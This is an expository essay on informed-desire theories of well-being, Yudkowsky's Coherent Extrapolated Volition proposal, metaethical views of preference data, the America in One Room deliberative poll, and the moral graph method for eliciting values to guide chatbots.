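Lonnie's adviser has to compare only two drinks. An adviser who ranked whole lives would have to know what each was like from the inside, and Sobel argued in 1994 that no one could. For example, someone who had experienced many first kisses could no longer experience another as a person who had never been kissed would. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a person notices and enjoys depends on her character, so to appreciate a hermit's life fully, an adviser might need traits that would prevent her from appreciating a politician's.

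Each way of informing the adviser has a defect. Written reports leave out how a life feels. Living the lives one after another changes her. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but the shock of remembering many incompatible lives might leave her unable to give advice.

The most promising reply is to require less of the adviser. Ruth never chooses among all possible lives, so a separate adviser could compare each pair of options she actually faces. According to Sobel, the philosopher David Lewis required only that the idealised person be able to imagine her options accurately, not that she know every truth about the world. This approach works well for small choices, but for large ones the advisers' preferences might form a circle. One might prefer nursing to farming, the next farming to teaching, and the third teaching to nursing,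 which leaves Ruth with no best option. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being, though he conceded that they would be weakened if nobody could make sense of a fully informed adviser.

### When the order of learning matters

Suppose Ruth is thinking of becoming a nurse. We can score her attitude from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and it starts at 0. An afternoon with a grateful patient moves it halfway from wherever it is towards 1. A terrible night shift moves it halfway towards −1. The two experiences have these effects:

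| Order | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, then night shift | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Night shift, then patient | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The same two experiences leave her against nursing in one order and in favour of it in the other, and ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders. Brandt's repetition would not help. If the two experiences kept alternating, her attitude would settle into a swing between ⅓ and −⅓, always decided by the most recent experience. This is only a toy model, but people do seem to form many of their values this way, from whichever friends and books they happened to meet first.

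A subjectivist can reply that something is clearly good for Ruth if she would want it after learning the facts in nearly any order, and that otherwise there is no definite answer. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that many useful terms are vague, and that some people really are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair it takes not to be. Lonnie would want clear fluids whatever he learned first. But choices of career, partner or religion seem especially likely to depend on the order, and those are the choices people most want help with.

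### An adviser too strange to trust

Carlsmith also worries that a fully informed version of a person would be more like a god than like that person. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal in terms Carlsmith would understand, and Carlsmith could create a field of happy puppies instead. If he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, he would prefer the lights, but he doesn't know whether that is a reason to trust galaxy Joe or to avoid the process.

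Sobel's 1994 article gives a darker version, in which an adviser who had known far richer lives might see Ruth's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Ruth would be better off dead.

Railton answers this objection by asking what the adviser would want if she were about to be in Ruth's condition and circumstances, with Ruth's abilities and attachments. Someone about to become Ruth has strong reason to care how Ruth's life goes. This keeps the adviser from feeling contempt for Ruth, but it doesn't make her advice intelligible.

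Another reply is to idealise less, giving the adviser only the facts that bear on the choice and otherwise leaving her mind unchanged. Ruth would recognise this adviser, much as she would recognise herself after a long talk with a doctor. But the adviser would still be ignorant of some things, and a theorist has to decide how much she should know. If he stops adding facts while the advice still sounds sensible to him, he is relying on his own opinion of what is good for Ruth, which the adviser was supposed to determine.

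### Enoch's question

David Enoch turned this suspicion into a general challenge in "Why Idealize?" (2005). Suppose someone checks the time on his watch. He has good reason to charge the battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a charged watch shows it more reliably. If the time *were* whatever his watch showed, he would have no such reason, since the watch would be right by definition even with a low battery.

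The same goes for preferences. If Ruth's good is independent of what she wants, better information may help her to recognise it. But subjectivists hold that her wants determine her good. Enoch asks why, in that case, they don't use her actual wants instead of idealised ones. They can answer that idealised wants give more plausible results, but this looks like adjusting the theory to fit conclusions they had already reached some other way.

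Sobel replies by comparing idealisation to an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, experts might have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. They are trying to show her accurately what each flavour is like, and they can do this without knowing beforehand which one should win. In the same way, Sobel says, an idealised person needs what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of her options. A woman who wants to marry a man she has badly misjudged wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If she would still want it after an accurate forecast, her desire is for the actual marriage. A subjectivist therefore has a reason to prefer informed desires that doesn't depend on what those desires turn out to be.

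Enoch stood by the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey agrees with Sobel that subjectivism itself calls for idealisation, but thinks most subjectivists have chosen the wrong kind.

Sobel's reply seems right, but it only justifies giving Ruth an accurate picture of her options, which is all Lonnie needed. It doesn't justify the other conditions philosophers tend to add, such as calm, empathy or consistency. Carlsmith asks why we should listen to a person when they are calm rather than emotional. Ruth may know exactly what it would be like to forgive her sister and want to do so only when she is moved, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't help us decide which mood to trust. The tasting also avoids the problem of order, because a taster can rinse their mouth between samples, but a person can't clear away the effects of one life before sampling another.

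### Extending the idea to humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a goal for a machine far more intelligent than people. The machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where people's wishes, idealised in this way, agreed.

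He explains the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not help him. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but says he is doing it because Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the machine predicted that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

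Such predictions can fail, and Yudkowsky names three ways to measure how far to trust them:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are.
- *Muddle* is how far the wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

The machine would be more cautious when any of these was high, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we couldn't follow. That might justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not filling everyone's life with it. This is a sensible way to treat galaxy Joe, because he could veto a mistake but couldn't impose what he wants.

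Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one shared by 60%. In the same document, however, he called the proposal obsolete. He had written it partly as a description of a good place to live, but came to think it should only be a first step, in which the machine determines what kind of system people's idealised selves would want to replace it. The replacement could have different rules about agreement.

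### Would people's wishes converge?

The plan achieves little unless idealised people agree on a good deal. Yudkowsky expects some agreement, partly because some disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that hatred tends to cancel out while love adds up. For example, Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but people who love everyone want the same thing.

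The argument about hatred works only when the two sides are evenly matched. If 80% of a population despises the other 20%, its members' wishes can still be combined. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that ruling out a future in which 80% of idealised humanity votes to exclude the rest would mean imposing his own values on everyone. His only safeguard is a person who can switch the machine off after seeing what it would do.

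The argument from factual mistakes is stronger, but some disagreements don't seem to depend on them. When the Moral Machine's users favoured sparing children and the German commission refused to rank people by age, neither side seemed to be missing a fact about cars. More thought might lead them to agree, or it might give each side better arguments. If the machine found that humanity didn't want anything coherent, Yudkowsky would have it shut down visibly rather than force an answer.

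*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010) defends the approach as an alternative to programming a specific moral theory into a machine. Programmers who use it don't have to choose between, say, hedonism and its rivals. But Yudkowsky points out that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, and the programmers still have to decide whose minds to include, how far to extrapolate them and what counts as agreement.

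### The search for a privileged procedure

Carlsmith asks whether anything could make one way of idealising a person the correct one. Facts about the world don't seem to be enough, because two people who know everything could still disagree about how much weight to give simple principles that conflict with strong intuitions.

Ruth's own views about how to reflect, such as trusting slow thinking and distrusting salesmen, may not settle the matter. People are often as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to do, and if her present views on reflection were final, she could never be wrong about them. We would also need a reason why these views should overrule her other ones. If the method of reflection she favours would lead her to stop caring about an old friend, she might reject the method instead.

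Asking instead which procedure she would choose if she were already idealised is circular, because the answer depends on which procedure idealised her. Too many procedures would also pass this test. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing. Checking the first procedure with a second, and the second with a third, has no natural stopping point.

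All reasonable procedures may give roughly the same answers, in which case none of this would matter much, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that they do. He concludes that people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers and trust some more than others, but can't let those selves determine what is valuable, and must at some point decide for themselves what to care about.

This conclusion hardly affects Lonnie. He already wants to feel better, and his craving for milk rests on a mistake about what would help. The conclusion matters much more for someone who has no mistaken beliefs but can't decide what she wants most, because she hoped idealisation would decide for her.

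### What the data show under three views of value

Metaethics studies what claims about value mean and whether any of them are true. The answers determine what a measured preference could be evidence of. One example of such a preference comes from the survey in which about two thirds of American smokers said they wanted to stop.

The moral realists whom Street argued against can treat the smokers' answers like readings from an instrument. The answers are evidence that stopping is good for smokers if people can detect facts about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Realists can easily answer Enoch's question, because they idealise preferences for the same reason they charge a watch, which is to get a more accurate reading. They have more difficulty explaining why human preferences should track independent values at all, which is the problem Street's evolutionary argument raises.

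On theories that make value depend on the valuer's attitudes, survey answers are evidence of another psychological fact, either what people actually want or what they would want if informed. If it is what they actually want, an honest answer from someone who knows her own mind is enough. Otherwise, researchers have to use the answers to predict what people would want with more information. They can check part of that prediction by informing some smokers and asking them again. They would also need to know people's reasons, since a wish that rests on a false belief is more likely to disappear once people learn the facts. Railton calls himself a realist, but his account of a person's good belongs here because it depends on what the person would want. He says the same of morality, which he describes as "objective, though relational".

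A drawback of these theories is that they don't rule out harmful goals. *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI would keep this goal after learning everything, it makes no mistake by its own standard. The same is true of a clear-headed sadist. A subjectivist can still oppose both for the sake of what she herself values.

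Error theorists, following J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977), think that moral claims are meant to describe objective values, and that they are false because no such values exist. Someone who extends this view to well-being must say that no survey could show that stopping smoking is good for anyone. A survey could still show what smokers want and help predict which of them will buy patches or vote for a tax. A government that wanted to help smokers could use these findings, but it could not claim that they, or anything else, proved it right.

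The subjectivist and the error theorist can be closer than they look. Enoch holds that everyday thinking about value assumes an independent order of facts, and he allows, for the sake of argument, that this assumption may be false. A subjectivist who agrees that it is false can propose using "good for Ruth" to mean what an informed Ruth would want. Enoch concedes that his challenge has much less force against someone who openly revises the meaning in this way. An error theorist could adopt the revised meaning too. The two might then agree about every survey and disagree only about whether people had been making a mistake before the revision.

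### Ruth tries the machine

The three views differ when two reasonable procedures give opposite answers. Carlsmith imagines people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss and come to regard it as the highest good because it rewards their brains so strongly. Suppose Ruth, who would refuse such a machine today, could reflect in either of two ways.

In the first case, she spends a month in the machine and a month outside it, remembers both vividly, and then chooses the machine. In the second, she stays outside and learns every fact about the machine that words can convey, including what she would choose after a trial. She talks it over with her son and her friends for a month, and then refuses the machine. The trial gives her knowledge that no description can match, but it might also change what she cares about, a risk she avoids by staying outside.

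A realist will say that at most one of these answers is right about what is good for Ruth. He can ask whether the trial would have won her over even if the machine were bad for her, as heroin might, and whether she refused after the discussion only because words can't convey bliss. Experiments could show how each procedure changes people's minds. But he needs an independent reason to think that contact with reality is, or isn't, worth giving up pleasure for before he can call one of those changes a distortion.

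A subjectivist has to say which procedure counts. Sobel's perfect forecast favours the trial if the trial only shows Ruth what the machine is like. If it also gives her a new desire, her choice may show what is good for the person she has become rather than the person she was before. An adviser in Railton's style would avoid the trial's effect on Ruth, but the adviser would need to learn about bliss somehow, and that might change the adviser too. If neither procedure has the better claim, there is no fact about which life is better for Ruth, and Carlsmith would say that she has to choose which of her possible selves to listen to.

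An error theorist, who doubts all objective value, would say that neither answer is correct. Both predictions can still be true, and Ruth can use them. If she now wants to stay with her son, she can turn down the trial because she knows that a month in the machine would probably end that wish.

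## Deliberative polls and moral graphs

Researchers can't consult a fully informed version of Ruth, but they can give real people facts, arguments and time to think, and then ask again what they want. The new answers may be a better guide to endorsed preferences, those people approve of having after reflection. Deliberative polls use this approach to study opinions about policy, and a newer method, the moral graph, uses it to study what people pay attention to when they choose.

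### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to show what the public would think about an issue if it had a good chance to consider it. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on America in One Room, a poll held in Dallas in September 2019. It worked as follows:

1. The organisers prepared a briefing with the best arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. People with opposing views checked it for balance.
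2. A research organisation recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters. Before seeing the briefing, they rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
3. Over a long weekend, they discussed the proposals in randomly chosen groups of about 13. A moderator took each group through the arguments on both sides.
4. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
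5. The participants rated the proposals again in private. They never had to vote as a group or reach a consensus, and all but three completed this second survey.
6. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times, without the briefing or the discussions.

On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans began far apart, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. By Sunday, the two parties' average ratings had moved closer on 22 of the 26. Some of the largest shifts were these:

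| Proposal | Party | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every newborn a savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep DACA, which protects people who came illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
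| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

Participants also felt more warmly towards the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose by 13.07 points among participants and fell by 0.69 in the control group. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, 13.76 points, which excludes any change caused by answering the same questions twice or by that month's news.

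On all 26 proposals, participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle, and they moved significantly further than voters in the control group who had started at the same extremes. The comparison is needed because some of the participants' movement would have happened without any discussion, since someone who has chosen 10 can only stay there or come down.

The comparison can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. The participants read a briefing, heard arguments, questioned experts and spent three days with strangers. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information barely changed their opinions. Discussion therefore seems to matter, but it can change people's minds through social pressure as well as through reasons. A second control group that spent a weekend together talking about something else would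 help separate the effect of learning about the issues from the effect of getting to know one's opponents.

### Reasons or pressure

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes. If most people in a room lean one way, they will hear more arguments for that side. They also compare themselves with others and adjust their views to fit in.

Fishkin's design should weaken both effects. The briefing and the moderators supply arguments that a one-sided group would miss, and the questionnaires let people disagree with their group privately. Participants also expect to explain their views to others. The psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that this expectation makes people try harder to be accurate, instead of defending what they already believe.

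Two parties can converge while the whole group shifts in the direction it already leaned, so the narrowing gap between them doesn't by itself refute Sunstein. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, turned the ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants began below 5 on all five issues, so Sunstein's argument would predict a move to the left on each. They moved left on four issues but right on the economy, and the move right is hard to explain as a group following its own lean.

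More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This makes open bias unlikely, though participants may not notice if a moderator gives some arguments more time than others. A briefing that is fair to both sides of every proposal can still influence the result through the choice of proposals. The organisers could test for this by having two committees write separate briefings and giving each briefing to a random half of the groups. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, the details of the briefing would matter less.

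Stanford University (2021) reports that opinions also shifted because participants learned how a policy would affect other people personally. No undocumented immigrants took part in the Dallas event, which was limited to registered voters, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. If Ruth changes her rating after hearing about someone's cousin, she has learned something relevant that she might not have learned in another discussion group. Her new rating may also be a moral judgement about immigrants rather than a guide to her own good.

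### Ten months later

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020. The participants' average scores had mostly drifted back:

| Issue | Before the weekend | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

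Compared with the control group, the participants showed no clear lasting change in their policy views. They had also lost much of their new warmth towards the other party.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't defeat the purpose of the poll, which is to consult people while the issues are fresh in their minds. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. The reply is good if participants changed their minds for reasons they later forgot, but much weaker if they did so because they had come to like the people they were arguing with. The decay fits either explanation, so it can't show whether the original change was legitimate or arbitrary. Mailing a random half of the participants a reminder of the arguments to read alone would be more informative. If their views shifted again, the arguments probably caused the first shift.

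The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people voted. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think deliberation made people follow politics more closely and take their own opinions more seriously. But the participants were more liberal and better educated than the control group from the start. They also included about 3 percentage points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans, which could account for roughly 8 points of the 24-point difference in Biden's lead.

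In a statistical model that accounted for such differences, participants with moderate views still supported Biden more than expected. The weekend's shift in policy opinions raised the estimated chance of voting for him by only about 2 percentage points, so it does not explain most of the difference in support.

Where people had never heard the case against their own side, the second survey is probably better evidence of what they want than the first. Democrats who stopped supporting the savings bonds, for example, had worried about the cost of such proposals and the national debt. But some participants may have had no opinion until they formed one in Dallas. If so, the important question is whether they would have formed much the same opinion in another group, with another briefing. One could begin by checking how far apart the poll's 40 or so groups ended up.

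### From slogans to values

A deliberative poll produces ratings but doesn't record the reasons for them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect something closer to reasons, which developers could use to train chatbots. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and doesn't treat merely as a means. If Ruth is picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, she may check that it is open and that they can talk intimately there. Only the second reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

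Their method begins with an interview by a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Suppose Ruth considers how ChatGPT should answer a parent whose 10-year-old son won't do his homework. She first says that children should do as they are told. The chatbot asks about a time when she handled something similar, or about someone she admires, and what that person paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to look for. A card about discipline, for instance, lists role models and the sense of achievement from disciplined actions. Ruth can revise her card until she is satisfied.

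Next, GPT-4 writes stories about people who used to choose by one value and now choose by another. Ruth reads three of them and says whether each person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value captures what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. When a majority agrees that a change made someone wiser, an arrow is drawn from the old value to the new one. The arrow applies only in a particular context, such as advising a parent about motivation. The values and arrows together make up the moral graph.

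### A graph of three values

In the trial's parenting question, participants considered discipline, curiosity and a healthy family environment. They agreed that curiosity was wiser than discipline because it fosters a sense of achievement more effectively. They didn't think either curiosity or a healthy family environment was wiser than the other, since each matters in its own way. The graph therefore has only one arrow among these three values, from discipline to curiosity.

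Klingefjord and colleagues pick the winning values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. Imagine a walker who follows an arrow 85% of the time (the usual setting) and otherwise jumps to a value at random. If she reaches a value with no arrow leading out, she always jumps. Each value's score is the share of her time that she spends there. Let $b$ be the share that each value receives from random jumps. Curiosity also receives 85% of discipline's share, so

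$$\underbrace{b}_{\text{discipline}}+\underbrace{1.85b}_{\text{curiosity}}+\underbrace{b}_{\text{family}}=1,\qquad b\approx0.26.$$

Curiosity scores 0.48. Discipline and family environment each score 0.26, although participants judged only discipline to be less wise than something else.

Suppose, contrary to the trial, that people also judged it wiser to move from curiosity to family environment. The shares become $b$, $1.85b$ and $2.57b$, and the scores are 0.18 for discipline, 0.34 for curiosity and 0.47 for family environment. The new arrow moves family environment from joint last to first. If every arrow counts equally, the result would be the same even if 60 people had judged the move from discipline to curiosity and only 10 had judged the move from curiosity to family environment.

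Klingefjord and colleagues consider this an advantage. They compare it to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals. But the method assumes that if curiosity is wiser than discipline, and family environment is wiser than curiosity, then family environment is also wiser than discipline. They acknowledge that this assumption needs more testing.

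### Five hundred Americans

The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each typically spent 15 minutes on it, and together they produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% said the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. An appendix treats the second figure as showing that people endorsed the winning value over their own, but someone can accept that a vote was fair and still disagree with the result.

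Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that the method would bring out expertise without anyone deciding who the experts were. On the abortion question, they looked at 60 conversations in which people mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it concerns one value, which came up in only 22% of those conversations.

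Participants selected values that came from their own question 38.2% of the time and values from other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply well to new situations. But the rates might also be similar because the values were too vague to exclude much, which the method is supposed to prevent.

One published interview shows how a real disagreement can get lost. A Christian woman began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot eventually produced a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was about her own interactions with ChatGPT, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". The card omits her restriction, although the graph is meant to guide how a chatbot treats everyone.

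### Is "wiser" more than "preferred"?

When Ruth says that curiosity is wiser than discipline, she is reporting a ranking, so her answer is a stated preference of some kind. It is close to Sen's metarankings because it ranks two ways of ranking options.

Klingefjord and colleagues answer that they are asking whether the new value does better at what the old one was for, not which value people happen to prefer. They think people can judge this one step at a time, without an ultimate theory of what is good. The two questions do seem different. Ruth might care more about a happy home than about curiosity, yet deny that a parent who came to agree with her had become wiser. The participants drew the same distinction when they left those two values unconnected.

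It is less clear whether people always answered the question as intended. Klingefjord and colleagues say the stories make this more likely but concede that they don't guarantee it. The stories also give participants a reason to choose one of the answers. In the published example, the character realises that curiosity can drive achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. That is a factual claim about children, and the only evidence Ruth gets for it is a fictional parent's experience. She may be agreeing only that the change would be wise if the claim were true.

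The trial's graph contained only one small cycle. This may be because people share a sense of what is wiser, or because GPT-4 wrote more persuasive stories in one direction than in the other. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

A researcher could also show half of the participants a story about someone moving from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally well-written story about the reverse change. If 75% of the first group and 20% of the second said the person had become wiser, participants would be distinguishing between the values. If the figures were 75% and 70%, they would mostly be approving of a well-told story about personal growth.

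### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents the moral graph as one example of a "thick model of value". A preference ordering leaves out the reasons behind a ranking, and written principles can be too vague to settle a case. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. A thick model adds structure by specifying, for example, what counts as a value and how one value supports or improves on another.

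Edelman and colleagues describe four ways of adding this structure:

- counting something as a value only if it has the right subject or form, which might rule out mere means such as acquiring wealth
- requiring a connection to what people do, such as a community's practices or someone's experience of a moral problem
- checking that the value remains beneficial from different points of view and in different situations
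- requiring a new value to be a demonstrable improvement on an earlier one

They compare these rules to a grammar, which limits how people can put a sentence together but not what they can say. The moral graph uses the first and last of these rules. More broadly, they want institutions as well as AI systems to keep track of what people value, so that a user's wish for meaningful connection doesn't turn into a company's target for daily users. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

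Edelman and colleagues share the objection that economists can't clean up people's preferences without a value judgement from outside their theory. Thick models may need one too. Someone may sincerely regard making wrongdoers suffer as part of living well and attend closely to it when choosing, so it could meet the formal criteria for a value. Removing it would require people to judge that another value improves on it, and they might not. Excluding malice would then take a separate moral rule, as with the Moral Machine votes.

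A thick model could still help interpret America in One Room, because Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes of value that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure. Imagine a Republican who comes to support DACA in Dallas because she realises that some of the people it protects remember no other country. By July she opposes it again. Her July answer may be the better considered one if she has since found a reason that outweighs the first, but it may be drift if she has spent ten months among people who never mention the subject. Her ratings would be the same in both cases, so the researchers would have to ask her why she changed her mind.
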